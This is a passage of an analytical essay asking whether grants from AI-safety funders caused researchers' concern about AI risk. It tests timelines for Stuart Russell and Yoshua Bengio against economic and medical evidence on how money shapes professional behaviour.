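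| Event taken as the date of the grant | When | The interview came |
|---|---|---|
| Musk's pledge and the call for proposals | January 2015 | After |
| Applications | By the end of March 2015 | At about the same time |
| The panel's decision | Late June 2015 | Before |
| Announcement of the winners | July 2015 | Before |
| Start of most projects | By September 2015 | Before |

The institute's website gives two more dates. *AI Researcher Stuart Russell* (Kumar, 2016), dated 30 September 2016, describes the award. *Value Alignment and Moral Metareasoning* (Future of Life Institute), dated 1 February 2023, lists the same project and sum. Anyone who took the later date as the date of the award would place it more than three years after Russell published a book about the danger, and would conclude that the book came first.

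The relevant date depends on which explanation is being tested. For conversion, it is the date of the award, because money can change someone's mind only once they have it or know it is coming. For anticipation, it is when the researcher could first reasonably hope for a grant, which for most applicants in this round was January 2015. For selection, it is the date of the funder's decision. Testing whether money sustained a view would mean looking at renewals and, above all, at what the researcher said after the money ran out.

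The hope of a grant is also a weaker influence than a grant already received. Only 37 of the roughly 300 applicants won funding, so in March 2015 a typical applicant had about a one in eight chance. Russell, who had drafted the institute's open letter, presumably had better odds than most.

### Stuart Russell's statements and grants

Russell is a useful test case because successive editions of his textbook show what he was willing to print over 15 years, and because the two grants that critics would point to are both public. The textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, which he wrote with Peter Norvig, is the standard introduction to the field.

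**The textbook, 1995 to 2010.** In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell recalls that the 1995 first edition of his AI textbook ended with a section called "What If We Do Succeed?", which mentioned good and bad outcomes but reached no firm conclusion. In *Defining Intelligence* (2017), an Edge essay, he called the picture of that time "fairly balanced". He could see that people might have trouble controlling machines smarter than themselves, but he did not yet understand well why control would fail.

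The section came out twenty years before the Future of Life Institute's award, but it hardly amounts to concern about AI risk, since it raises a question and leaves it open. The timing does show that Russell was interested in the subject long before anyone paid him to study it. He ran a workshop on the long-term effects of AI in the late 1990s and came away thinking that most of his colleagues were not interested.

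The second edition, of 2003, was blunter. Its chapter *Philosophical Foundations* lists six risks of developing AI, starting with lost jobs and ending with the possibility that success "might mean the end of the human race". Taken literally, that meets the definition of AI risk concern. The chapter also says that people in the field would have a moral duty to redirect their research if AI were likely to do more harm than good. Still, textbook authors list many possibilities that don't worry them, and this list also includes having too much leisure time. The sentence shows that Russell and Norvig thought extinction worth mentioning when safety philanthropy had nothing to offer a mainstream computer scientist, but not how probable they thought it was.

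By the third edition the item had become an argument. *AGI and Friendly AI in the dominant AI textbook*, a forum post that quotes the edition at length, notes that extinction took up three and a half pages, while each of the other risks got a paragraph or two. Russell and Norvig described three ways in which an AI system could do great harm:

- It might misread the world, as when a missile-defence system detects an attack that isn't happening and launches a counterattack.
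- It might have the wrong goal. A system built to minimise human suffering could decide that the surest way is to have no humans.
- It might learn its way into behaviour that nobody intended. The authors considered this the most serious of the three.

For the third danger, Russell's textbook drew on two papers from 2008, one by Eliezer Yudkowsky and one by Steve Omohundro. Yudkowsky worked at a small institute funded by donations, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Donors' money may therefore have influenced the textbook indirectly, several years before Russell received any. That doesn't count against his causal independence, but it makes his agreement with Yudkowsky less informative.

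But Russell and Norvig did not merely follow Yudkowsky. One reader of the forum post complained that their textbook's remedy, a system of checks and balances, was not what Yudkowsky had proposed, and that they had either misunderstood him or quietly disagreed. In Goldman's terms, people who change an argument as they pass it on are at least not reflecting it blindly.

Russell writes in *Human Compatible* that by 2013 he had become convinced that AI risk was possibly the most important question facing humanity. This is the strongest candidate for the start of his concern. That November he presented his ideas in public for the first time, to an audience of mostly retired people at an art museum in south London. He ranked superintelligent AI above four other candidates for the biggest event in the future of humanity, including a catastrophe that kills everyone and a visit from a superior alien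 civilisation. He told the audience that success in creating it would be the biggest event in human history "and perhaps the last".

Russell's talk came 20 months before the Future of Life Institute's award and 33 months before Open Philanthropy's large grant, so neither could have caused his concern. The Future of Life Institute did not yet exist, and Musk had not pledged any money. Of the three rows in the odds table, the one with no funder fits best, but not perfectly, because a handful of organisations already had money for work on AI risk. One was Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which the donor Jaan Tallinn had helped to found in 2012. Russell was on its advisory board by February 2014, so his connection with it may be older than the talk, although advising an institute is very different from depending on its grants.

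The main weakness of this evidence is that it comes from Russell himself. He published his account in 2019, three years after receiving his largest grant in this area, and people often remember changes of mind as earlier and more clear-cut than they were. The talk is easier to trust than the date he says he became convinced, because it had a place, a month and an audience.

Russell spoke with GiveWell on 28 February 2014, when it was looking into the social implications of AI. One of his two interviewers was Alexander Berger, who now runs Coefficient Giving. GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014) is the earliest public record of contact between Russell and the people who became his main funder.

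Two months later, while *Transcendence*, a film about a superintelligent machine, was in cinemas, he signed an article in the Independent. Hawking, Russell and colleagues (2014) wrote in *Transcendence Looks at the Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, published on 1 May, that treating the idea as science fiction might be the worst mistake in history. They wrote that creating AI would be the biggest event in history and that "it might also be the last". The Kurzweil Library reprinted that line within days in *Are we taking AI seriously enough?* (2014), so the claim does not rest on anybody's memory.

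The better case is that Russell's statement came before the money. Before the conversation with GiveWell, he had stated the view in the London talk, nearly three years before the award in 2016, and more cautiously in two editions of a textbook. The article came after that conversation, so a critic who treats the article as his first statement and the conversation as the start of the grant can say that the funder came first. The critic's dates are accurate, but the critic leaves out the earlier statements and treats a conversation as a payment.

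The article had other links to later funding. Hawking and colleagues named four institutes that worked on the risks, including the new Future of Life Institute. Co-author Max Tegmark's institute would fund Russell 14 months later. CSER's *Complacency in the face of AI risk* lists three of the four authors, Tegmark, Hawking and Russell, as advisers to the centre. They had plainly been talking to the same people, so their four signatures are weaker evidence than four separate articles would have been.

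Russell drafted the open letter that came out of the Puerto Rico conference in January 2015 and was the first to sign it, Quanta Magazine reported. Musk was the 37th signatory, and he gave the letter as his reason for donating, so the statement seems to have helped cause the grant. Some of the money then went to Russell, whose award was about 5% of what the institute gave out that July.

Musk's pledge can't have prompted a letter that came before it. But the letter called for "expanded research", and its main author did that kind of research for a living. Scientists often write such letters partly in the hope that somebody will pay for the work. Taken alone, the letter is about as consistent with hope of funding as with independent concern. This ambiguity matters little for Russell, because he had made a stronger statement eight months earlier, in a newspaper article that raised the possibility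 that human history could end. A critic who attributes his concern to the hope of a grant would have to show what he hoped for in 2013.

The Future of Life Institute awarded Russell a grant in July 2015, after he had made all of these statements, so the grant did not lead him to the views he expressed in them. It did give him a financial tie to an institute he was already helping. *New Center for Human-Compatible AI* (Conn, 2016) mentions that he sat on the institute's scientific advisory board.

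On 29 August 2016 the Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016) announced that Open Philanthropy had awarded Berkeley $5,555,550 over five years, about 16 times the earlier award, to launch the centre under Russell's leadership. Open Philanthropy's account of the grant listed Russell's other research funding at the time: roughly $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, about $280,000 from the Pentagon's research agency, and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that funds research in many fields. He could evidently raise money from funders whose main interest was not existential risk.

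The foundation had discussed supporting Russell several times before 2016, and it chose him partly because he was already more focused on these risks than any comparably senior academic it knew of. He may have hoped for something from those talks, but the grant itself could not have caused his concern, because it came nearly three years after he told a London audience that AI might be the last event in human history.

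The date of Russell's first funding from Open Philanthropy is uncertain. GiveWell records that Open Philanthropy put $1,186,000 into the Future of Life Institute's 2015 grant round, about a sixth of the total. The money paid for strong proposals that Musk's gift would not have covered, and Russell's may have been one of them. If so, his first funding from Open Philanthropy came in July 2015 rather than August 2016, which is still after the talk, the article and the letter.

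From that point on, timing alone can't show that Russell's statements were independent of the money. *Defining Intelligence* appeared six months after the large grant and *Human Compatible* three years after it, so a reader may reasonably ask whether the money had made him more alarmed. The best check is to compare what he said before and after. In May 2014, before any grant, he and his co-authors wrote that success in AI would be the biggest event in history and might also be the last. He wrote almost exactly the same thing in the preface to *Human Compatible*, after receiving nearly $6 million in awards. The money may have given him reasons to keep saying it, but it doesn't seem to have changed what he said.

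## When money was expected

People respond to money they hope to get as well as money they have. A warning made in the hope of a grant looks the same in the public record as a sincere one, because researchers rarely write down such hopes and date them.

### Why order can mislead

Economists have known this problem for a long time, because they study people who plan. In 1969 the econometrician Clive Granger proposed a test of causation that relies on order in time. Econlib's *Clive W. J. Granger* gives the definition: one series of measurements "Granger-causes" another if its past values improve a forecast based on the other's own past. In symbols, x Granger-causes y if

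error in forecasting y from past y and past x < error in forecasting y from past y alone

The test became popular because it is easy to run. Hendry and Teräsvirta (2013), in *Clive Granger*, warn that adding another variable can reverse the test's conclusions.

A lecture slide, Columbia University's *Why social sciences are different (1)*, gives the usual joke example, in which Christmas card sales Granger-cause Christmas. The cards come first every year, but people buy them because they know Christmas is coming. The test avoids this mistake if the data include a calendar, which predicts Christmas perfectly, so card sales add nothing to the forecast. For statements about AI, the nearest thing to a calendar is a list of funders' announcements and calls for proposals. If researchers' warnings tend to follow those announcements, the fact that they also precede the grants is much weaker evidence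 that their concern was independent.

The economist James Tobin (1969) made a similar complaint about the claim that the money supply drives the business cycle because it changes before incomes do. He built one model in which money had no effect and another in which it drove the cycle. Money appeared to lead income more convincingly in the model where it had no effect. Tobin concluded that timing is "no evidence about causation whatsoever". That is too strong for grants, since a grant can't have persuaded someone who had already stated the view. But it is about right when the question is whether a researcher was sincerely worried or hoped for funding, because in either case the statement comes before the grant.

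In 1978 Orley Ashenfelter found that trainees' average earnings tend to fall shortly before they enter a job training programme, a pattern now called Ashenfelter's dip. Anyone who compares earnings just before the course with earnings a year later will see a rise and credit the training. Smith (1996), in *Three Essays on the Economics of Evaluating Social Programs*, checked this against a national experiment that randomly assigned some applicants to a control group. The controls' average earnings returned to their old level within six months without the programme.

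Earnings seem to dip before training mainly because people sign up after something has gone wrong at work. Heckman and Smith (1999), in *The Pre-Program Earnings Dip and the Determinants of Participation*, found that changes in employment status drove participation more than changes in earnings did, and that training often served as a form of job search. But someone who stopped taking shifts because a course was about to start would produce the same dip, and a chart of average earnings wouldn't distinguish the two causes.

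The months before a grant are also a poor baseline, because researchers who have just been alarmed by a new AI system are unusually likely to apply to a safety funder. A critic who compares a researcher's views two years before the grant with those a year after will credit the money with a change that was already under way. Researchers may also start to sound alarmed in those months because they have heard that a call for applications is about to open. Evaluators of job training solved a similar problem by studying people who applied and were rejected. The Future of Life Institute's 2015 round rejected more than 250 applicants, although a panel chose the winners on merit rather than at random. The rejected applicants' later statements about AI would be better evidence than most of the dates in this dispute.

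### What anticipation requires

Hope of money can explain a statement only if four conditions held when the researcher made it. A funder existed, or was visibly on the way. The researcher knew about it. The funder could plausibly have chosen that researcher. And the researcher stood to gain more than the statement cost, which can be written as

(chance of a grant after speaking − chance of a grant after staying silent) × value of the grant > cost of speaking

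A professor who would get the money for technical work anyway gains nothing by adding a warning. A grant is also worth much less to its recipient than the announced sum, since most of it pays for students and equipment. In the Future of Life Institute's first round, about 300 applicants competed for about $7 million, so an average applicant could expect roughly $23,000 in research funds. Few professors would risk their reputation for that, though a student or a researcher with no other funding might.

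By 2013, the people who later gave most of the money were already interested in AI risk, but a computer scientist had nowhere to apply for a grant to work on it. Open Philanthropy's account of its early enquiries records that GiveWell spoke to Tallinn and to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2011. In 2013 Karnofsky met the institute with two scientific advisers, one of whom was Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic. Even in 2015, MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute each had only about $1 million a year, and they spent donors' money on their own work.

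Karnofsky was also not yet persuaded. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he wrote that his view of the importance of AI risk had changed "fairly dramatically" over several years. The FTX Future Fund later listed an essay he wrote in 2012 among the works that might have won a prize for the best critique of the fund's position on AI. Anyone who voiced concern in 2013 to please Open Philanthropy would have had to foresee that Karnofsky would change his mind.

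The month of a 2016 statement matters because from 6 May anyone who followed the subject could know that Open Philanthropy wanted to spend more. Musk's money had been public since January 2015. That autumn the article *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* described Open Philanthropy as the latest funder to make AI risk a chief concern. Being chosen for funding was harder than knowing about it, and a professor whom the funder's advisers knew had much more reason to hope for it than a stranger did. Open Philanthropy named seven professors at Berkeley, Cornell and Michigan who would work with Russell at the new centre. In 2014 Russell had suggested that GiveWell talk to four people, including one of those seven, Bart Selman of Cornell.

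For a typical young researcher making a statement in 2026, all four conditions hold. Funding is plentiful, training programmes recruit large cohorts, and the news covers both. The last condition often doesn't hold for staff at AI companies, who usually earn far more than a nonprofit could offer.

| Condition | 2013 | 2016 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A funder existed | Barely: a few donors to small institutes | Yes | Yes, including governments |
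| The researcher knew of it | Only within a small circle | Probably, after May | Almost certainly |
| The researcher could be chosen | Unlikely for most academics | Likely for well-connected professors | Likely for many students and professors |
| The gain exceeded the cost | Hard to see how | Possibly | Often, but seldom for company staff |

A researcher who meets every condition in the last column may still be sincere, because the conditions can rule out, or nearly rule out, anticipation of money but can't show that it happened.

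### Russell's talks with his funder

The gap between a statement and an award can be misleading if the funder and the researcher were already talking. On its page about the Berkeley grant, Open Philanthropy disclosed that it had discussed supporting Russell's work "several times with him in the past". It gave no dates for those conversations, but the first one on public record took place in February 2014, 30 months before the award. Open Philanthropy began to discuss a new centre in concrete terms only after it made AI a priority in 2016.

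Anyone who defends the independence of Russell's concern by counting back from August 2016 is therefore starting from the wrong date. Russell's newspaper article of May 2014, his open letter of January 2015 and his interview that March all came when he may have had some reason to hope for support, so the disclosure weakens all three as evidence of independence. It doesn't weaken the evidence from the London talk of November 2013 or the textbook, unless there were earlier discussions about support that nobody has made public.

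The notes of the 2014 conversation are the best evidence of what Russell hoped for. GiveWell recorded his view that the main obstacle was the lack of a technical framework for studying the risk. He suggested a retreat of a week or two for about a dozen researchers, after which it would probably take a few years to publish a framework and get some results. He thought government science funders, such as the Pentagon's research agency, might then pay for a full programme, but he considered money from them before that point "conceivable but unlikely".

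This could be read as a pitch, since retreats cost money and GiveWell advised donors. If so, it was a modest one, because the notes contain no request on behalf of his own laboratory, though GiveWell compiled them and kept only the main points. According to Open Philanthropy, GiveWell then paused its investigation when it heard about the conference planned for January 2015, so the prospective funder was not studying the question for part of this period.

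Russell told Open Philanthropy that he wouldn't announce a centre of this kind without substantial new money. The centre therefore depended on the grant, but this isn't evidence that his opinion about AI risk did. He had also applied to the National Science Foundation for $7 million to $10 million over ten years, which was more than Open Philanthropy gave him.

GiveWell also interviewed professors Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon, nine days before Russell (*A conversation with Tom Mitchell on February 19, 2014*), and Tom Dietterich of Oregon State, two months after him (*A conversation with Tom Dietterich on April 28th, 2014*). If talking with a prospective funder were enough to make a professor express alarm, Mitchell's and Dietterich's later statements should express it too, and a critic who believes that Russell was responding to the hope of a grant could start by checking them.

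### Grant calls and essay prizes

Applicants responding to a call for proposals on AI safety must explain how their work bears on the risk before they get any money, so the statement always precedes the grant. It is almost worthless as evidence of independence, because sincere and insincere applicants both have to write one. For some applicants, writing it may even produce the concern, since a person who spends a week explaining why their research could prevent a catastrophe may end up believing it. Defenders of the researchers' independence who search for statements that predate funding should leave out anything written for an application, and critics should not treat such a statement as a public warning.

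Essay prizes are a more direct case, because they pay for the statement itself. In September 2022 the FTX Future Fund offered between $15,000 and $1.5 million for work that would change or inform its views on AI. Nick Beckstead, who announced the competition, estimated that if someone built artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070, there was a 15% chance that humanity would go extinct or lose much of its potential through loss of control of AGI. He defined AGI roughly as AI that could do any human job for $25 an hour or less.

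The prize depended on how far an entrant moved that figure. The last column of the table gives the likelihood ratio an argument would need in order to move a judge that far.

| New estimate of the risk | Prize | Strength of argument needed |
|---|---|---|
| Below 3% | $1.5 million | 5.7 to 1 against catastrophe |
| 7% | $500,000 | 2.3 to 1 against |
| 35% | $500,000 | 3.1 to 1 in favour |
| Above 75% | $1.5 million | 17 to 1 in favour |

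The fund offered the same money for arguments in either direction, and in theory a sceptic had the easier job. It also offered $200,000 for a new standard statement of the case on any of its questions and $200,000 for a standard critique of its position. Beckstead admitted that the design might encourage people to disagree with the fund, but pointed out that those who agreed could still win the prize for a standard statement.

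A sceptic had to persuade judges who had spent tens of millions of dollars on the opposite assumption. The fund anticipated doubts about its impartiality and arranged for a panel of outside forecasters with good track records to review some entries. If the panel thought the fund had wrongly refused an entrant one of the largest prizes, the entrant would get at least $200,000, which might be much less than the missed prize.

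Nobody won the competition. FTX went bankrupt that November, the fund's staff resigned, and Beckstead added a note that payment now seemed very unlikely. People who had started essays had been working in the hope of money that never came. This kind of influence would not appear in grant records.

Open Philanthropy ran a smaller version in 2023, partly so that people who had started work for the FTX prizes might still publish it. Open Philanthropy (2023) offered $225,000 in six prizes and gave 67% of the marks for changing a judge's beliefs about when AGI would arrive or how dangerous it would be. The other 33% was for clarifying concepts. It kept the judges anonymous so that entrants couldn't write for one person's opinions, and disclosed that their estimates of catastrophe, supposing AGI by 2070, ran from about 5% to about 50%. There were 135 entries. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the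 Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, listed these winners:

| Prize | Winner | Subject of the essay |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow | Financial markets don't expect AGI within 30 years |
| $50,000 | Quintin Pope | Evolution is no evidence that AI will suddenly escape its makers' intentions |
| $37,500 | David Wheaton | AI that deceptively feigns good goals is less than 1% likely by default |
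| $37,500 | Zach Freitas-Groff | Estimating the risk from comparable classes of events |
| $25,000 | Michael Cohen | AI that learns by imitating people is probably safe |
| $25,000 | Alex Bates | How uncertainty about each input affects forecasts of AI risk |

At least four of the six argued against some part of the case for alarm. The foundation awarded a further $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for a 2022 forecasting tournament, whose results it considered the best recent challenge to its own view of AI. It had not funded the tournament, but two months after the tournament ended, the foundation recommended $6.3 million for the institute's future research, 28 times the contest's whole prize fund.

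The prizes rewarded disagreement more than agreement, but entrants had to accept that the probability of an AI catastrophe was worth estimating. An academic who thinks the whole subject distracts from the harm AI already does would have had little to submit. The prizes were also one-off payments, so a young researcher who wanted a salary for several years would still have looked to the grants. A critic who discounts warnings because the people who wrote them hoped for money should discount these sceptical essays for the same reason.

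### Statements that cost something

A statement is better evidence of sincerity if the speaker lost something by making it. Someone who speaks only for money will stay silent when they would lose more than they expect to gain, while someone who is really worried may speak anyway. The prospect of loss silences some people of both kinds, but it should silence more of those who speak only for money.

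In 2014 Russell described to GiveWell what discouraged AI researchers from taking up long-term risk. Some people in AI still regarded it as less than serious, a topic for science fiction and for a fringe that usually lacked technical credentials. Some saw talk of danger as an attack on the field by people afraid of technology. Time spent on the subject was also time away from research that was more likely to produce results. These deterrents make warnings from before 2015 more credible, but they add less credibility to Russell's than to a junior colleague's, because a tenured professor who had written the standard textbook had less to lose by looking eccentric.

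Expressing concern has different consequences in 2026. A graduate student on a safety fellowship loses almost nothing by voicing it to colleagues who share it, but an employee who gives up equity to speak, as Jacob Coxon did at Anthropic, makes a large sacrifice.

One objection is that researchers may make a statement that could hurt their reputation because they expect to gain from it later. Russell risked some ridicule in 2013, and within three years he had nearly $6 million in awards and a centre of his own. People who enter a neglected field early may end up leading it, so even someone motivated only by money might accept a few years with little funding.

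This objection is reasonable, but the gain should be judged by what the speaker could have expected at the time. In early 2014 Russell thought serious government money was years away and depended on research that nobody had yet done. Looking only at people who later received large grants also makes warning early seem a better investment than it was, because it leaves out those who did so and got nothing. The objection is much stronger for statements made after 2016, when others could see that Russell's early interest had led to funding and might reasonably hope for the same.

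A warning can also bring attention, book sales and invitations, and a person who wants those may accept a small salary. Such motives might be a good reason to doubt someone's sincerity, but they would not show that money from safety philanthropy had caused the concern.

### Making the claim testable

A critic can't show that a particular researcher warned about AI risk to get money if nothing the researcher did could count against that claim. This happens when the critic reads a warning followed by a grant as a successful bid for money, a warning with no grant as a failed bid, and a warning that left the researcher worse off as a long-term investment. Those readings would fit a sincere researcher just as well.

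Expected money still matters, because people respond to it and disclosure rules often miss it. An investigation by the journal Science, summarised by Medical Xpress (2018), found that some advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration later received significant payments from companies whose drugs they had reviewed, or from competitors. According to BioSpace, the agency requires advisers to disclose a "prospective employer" but not payments they anticipate.

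Later payments alone don't show that anyone's advice was biased. To show bias, it helps to test predictions that could have failed, as Tabakovic and Wollmann did in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018). They studied US patent examiners, many of whom leave for better-paid jobs at law firms that file patents. Using more than a million applications, they found that examiners who left for such jobs had granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to the firms that later hired them.

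That result could reflect friendship, or firms hiring people who already liked their work. So Tabakovic and Wollmann ran further tests of whether examiners were trying to please possible employers. If they were, they should also have favoured other firms near the one that hired them, because they couldn't know in advance which would have an opening. They granted 6.2% to 11% more patents to firms in the same postal district. As expected, the favouritism was stronger in years when firms were hiring. Examiners who left for firms also favoured firms near their old universities, where they were more likely to end up working, while examiners who stayed at the patent office did not.

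Tabakovic and Wollmann point out that a tacit understanding would leave the same pattern as a secret agreement. Not all studies of this kind find bias. Tabakovic and Wollmann cite earlier work on bank examiners that mostly found no sign of it, and a study in which law firms preferred to hire the harsher government prosecutors.

If a similar claim about AI risk were true, warnings would become more common after a funder announced new money, mainly among people who could apply for it, and less common after a large funder disappeared. The collapse of FTX in November 2022 provides one test. Hundreds of researchers and public figures signed a statement about extinction the following May, which seems to count against the claim. But OpenAI had released ChatGPT less than three weeks after FTX's bankruptcy, which gave people a new reason to worry just as one source of money vanished. A better test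 would compare researchers who were eligible for the lost funding with similar researchers who were not, because both groups had seen ChatGPT.

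## When the money came before the statement

A grant can convert a researcher only if it comes before the researcher's concern. Russell's grants could not have converted him because he was already concerned, but a grant that came first could have. The researcher may also have read papers, changed jobs and watched AI systems improve before giving the warning, and on timing alone, any of these would explain the concern as well as the grant does.

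Funding often comes before a researcher's first public statement just because the researcher was young when funded. A student who receives a stipend at 22 and publishes a first essay at 25 fits the pattern critics look for, regardless of what the student believed at 21.

The more common grants are, the less suspicion a grant received before a statement of concern should raise. If a grant caused a researcher's concern, the money almost certainly came before the statement. But some researchers who became concerned for their own reasons will also have had a grant first. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 20% of them did. Seeing the money first is then about five times as probable if the grant caused the concern, and an onlooker who began by seeing a 10% chance that the grant caused the concern should raise it to 36%. If 70% of them had a grant first, the ratio falls to about 1.4 and the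 onlooker's estimate rises only to 14%.

To go further, a critic has to know what it looks like when money changes what professionals do. The best measurements of this come from medicine.

### What payments do to doctors

Drug and device companies give American doctors more than $2 billion a year in personal payments, on top of research funding, according to *Pharmaceutical industry payments and delivery of non-recommended and low value cancer drugs* (2023). Most of it is free meals, travel, and fees for speaking or consulting. A federal law, the Physician Payments Sunshine Act, makes the companies report what they give, so researchers can match the payments with each doctor's prescriptions.

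Mitchell, Trivedi and colleagues searched five databases for their 2021 systematic review, *Are Financial Payments From the Pharmaceutical Industry Associated With Physician Prescribing?*, which covers 36 studies containing 101 separate analyses. Thirty studies found that doctors who took payments prescribed more of the paying company's drug, prescribed more branded drugs or had higher prescribing costs, depending on the study. Mitchell said in Memorial Sloan Kettering's *Researchers Review Physician Prescribing Practices Across a Wide Range of Specialties* that the pattern held across many specialties and classes of drug.

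Industry payments to doctors are often small. Perlis and Perlis (2016), in *Physician Payments from Industry Are Associated with Greater Medicare Part D Prescribing*, linked the 2013 payment reports to the Medicare records of 725,169 prescribers. About 47% had received something. The median was $138, though a few very large payments pulled the mean up to $1,750. Across the 12 specialties they examined, prescribing costs rose with the amount received, even after they adjusted for the doctor's sex, region and size of practice.

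These correlations could also arise from how sales representatives choose which doctors to buy lunch for. A representative with a limited budget will spend it on doctors who already prescribe a lot, and will spend most on the heaviest prescribers. Data from a single year can't separate this targeting from an effect of the lunches.

Carey, Daly and Li (2024), in *Nothing for Something*, avoided much of this problem by looking at timing. They studied cancer drugs that doctors administer to Medicare patients, and found that doctors' use of a company's drug rose by 4% in the 12 months after the company paid them. The rise began sharply in the month of the payment and faded within a year. If the company had just picked doctors who were already starting to favour the drug, the rise should have started earlier, and there would be no clear reason for it to fade. The payments also led doctors to start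 treating patients who were less likely to die, and the extra treatment did not improve survival.

In 2021, Carey, Ethan Lieber and Sarah Miller had found a similar pattern in Medicare's prescription drug programme. They compared each doctor's prescribing of a drug before and after a payment tied to it, and used unpaid doctors as a comparison group. Prescribing followed the same trend in both groups before the payment and diverged in the months just after. But when a drug lost its patent, the paid doctors moved their patients to generic versions just as quickly as the unpaid ones, so any loyalty the payments created was limited.

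Influence from payments appears quickly, favours the payer's own product, and tends to grow with the sum. If grants influenced AI researchers in the same way, their views would shift soon after the award, towards the funder's particular worry and not just towards worry about AI in general, and the shift would be larger among people who received more. A comparison group matters as much as any of these signs. The drug studies compared paid doctors with thousands of unpaid ones, but critics of AI researchers rarely name even one unfunded colleague for comparison.

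Even a proven effect says little about any one person. After a 4% rise, a doctor who would have given a drug 100 times gives it 104 times, so the payment accounts for only 4 of the 104:

share of the behaviour due to payment = (1.04 − 1) ÷ 1.04 ≈ 4%

The same arithmetic applies to warnings. If grants made researchers 50% more likely to become concerned about AI, a third of the concern among funded researchers would be due to the grants. For a critic to say of a particular funded researcher that the grant probably caused their concern, grants would have to more than double the rate. (This assumes that the researchers are otherwise alike and that grants never put anyone off.)

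An effect as small as 4% is also too small to detect in one person's record. A doctor whose prescriptions varied only by chance from year to year would need to write about 5,000 a year before a 4% change stood out. Few researchers make more than a few dozen public statements about AI risk in a career, so only a large change would show up in one researcher's history.

The drug studies and AI grants are also hard to interpret because the benefit often comes with attempts to persuade. A doctor who accepts a free lunch usually hears a sales talk too, and may prescribe more because the talk was persuasive rather than out of gratitude for the meal. A safety grant often comes with workshops, visits and conversations with the funder's advisers. A researcher won over by two years of such conversations would be much like the sceptic who took a fellowship for the salary. The money would have led to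 the concern, but perhaps by exposing the researcher to good evidence.

I would not expect the size of the effect to carry over from doctors to researchers.

A small gift should be less likely to make a researcher reverse a public position on the future of their field than to make a doctor prescribe one drug instead of another, because reversing the position takes much more thought. But grants are far larger than the lunches doctors receive, and they last for years.

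### Yoshua Bengio before 2023

Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal is a pioneer of deep learning, the technique behind today's AI systems. His case is a good test of whether funding changes researchers' views because he publicly dismissed the danger of AI, then received money from a safety philanthropy, and later became one of the best-known people warning about that danger.

| When | Money from safety philanthropy | Bengio's view |
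|---|---|---|
| January 2016 | Available to others, none known to his group | Fears of AI escaping control misread how AI works |
| July 2017 | $1.6 million over four years for his group | AI safety is worth researching |
| About 2019 | The grant is still running | Existential risk deserves attention but is a distant matter |
| Spring 2023 | The original grant has run its course | Catastrophe is possible within years |
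| Apparently 2024 | $2 million over two years for his institute | Already warning in public |
| 2025 | Several donors back his new nonprofit, LawZero | Already warning in public |

Knight (2016), in *Will Machines Eliminate Us?*, asked Bengio whether AI might begin to improve itself and become hard to control. Bengio replied that nobody built AI that way. He said machines did improve themselves, but very slowly and only at specialised tasks, and they were "still so stupid". He agreed that people should discuss the consequences of AI, but he was more worried about military uses, manipulative advertising and lost jobs.

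Some of the interview questions favored Bengio's view, including one that assumed AI wasn't about to take over the world. Still, he made clear that he was not concerned about AI risk. The interview also counts against the idea that he was seeking money, because Musk's $10 million had been public for a year and Bengio said nothing that would have pleased Musk.

Bengio's view seems to have shifted over the next 18 months. When Open Philanthropy announced its grant in 2017, a commenter on an online forum called his involvement a large change of mind. The commenter had found him dismissive at a conference three years earlier and thought the Future of Life Institute's conference earlier in 2017 had changed his view.

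This is one commenter's impression, and they said only that the conference "seems" to have caused the shift. If they are right, the grant did not cause it, but donors may still have contributed, since they funded the institute that held the conference. The case would then resemble the student's, who came to believe in AI risk at a retreat somebody else had paid for, except that Bengio was an established scientist who could judge the arguments for himself.

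Open Philanthropy's *Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms* (2017) explains why the foundation gave the institute, now called Mila, $2.4 million over four years. Bengio and his co-investigators received $1.6 million, and Joelle Pineau and Doina Precup of McGill University shared the rest. The foundation's staff had talked to Bengio beforehand and found "significant overlap between his perspective on AI safety and ours".

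That overlap existed before the award, so the award did not create it. The foundation appears to have selected Bengio partly for views he already held. Grant applicants have some reason to sound agreeable, but he had little need for this grant. His institute was already fairly well funded, and he told the foundation that he could usefully spend only another $400,000 a year on safety research. The foundation then gave him the full amount.

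"Overlap" also needn't have meant that Bengio feared extinction, since two people can agree that AI safety deserves research but disagree about how likely a catastrophe is or how soon it might come. The agreement was incomplete even on the research, because the foundation's technical advisers had reservations about parts of his plan.

Critics would have a stronger case if they quoted what the foundation hoped to achieve. It wanted more people who understood both machine learning and the risks of advanced AI, and many of the field's most talented researchers passed through Bengio's laboratory. It expected him to encourage his group to join the safety community, and it planned to visit Montreal and talk with him every year. It left him free to choose his projects. The grant thus came with an attempt at persuasion, though a fairly open-minded one, and the regular contact might slowly have brought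 Bengio round to the foundation's view.

In his 2023 essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio recalls reading a draft of Russell's *Human Compatible* in about 2019. It made him more aware that humanity might lose control of superhuman AI, and he understood the argument intellectually. But he still thought that human-level AI was decades to centuries away and that AI research was on a good course overall. He was glad that some people studied safety and was content to continue his own work on giving deep learning the ability to reason deliberately.

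After two years of funding, Bengio's views on AI risk were roughly those a curious outsider might have held. The doctors in Carey's studies responded to payments within months. Bengio's views don't seem to have changed much, although his group was receiving about $400,000 a year, nearly 3,000 times the median payment to a doctor. That money paid for research and was not his to keep.

### ChatGPT and Bengio's change of mind

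When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two, he was more impressed than disappointed. He concluded that the best systems had largely mastered language, which he had not expected, and GPT-4 then showed clear progress in reasoning. As far as he could tell, this came mostly from more computing power and training, without any new principle.

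He had also spent more than two years on a method that he thought might close the remaining gap. Putting these together, he cut his estimate of the time to human-level AI from decades or centuries to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence. That spring he signed an open letter calling for caution about systems more powerful than GPT-4.

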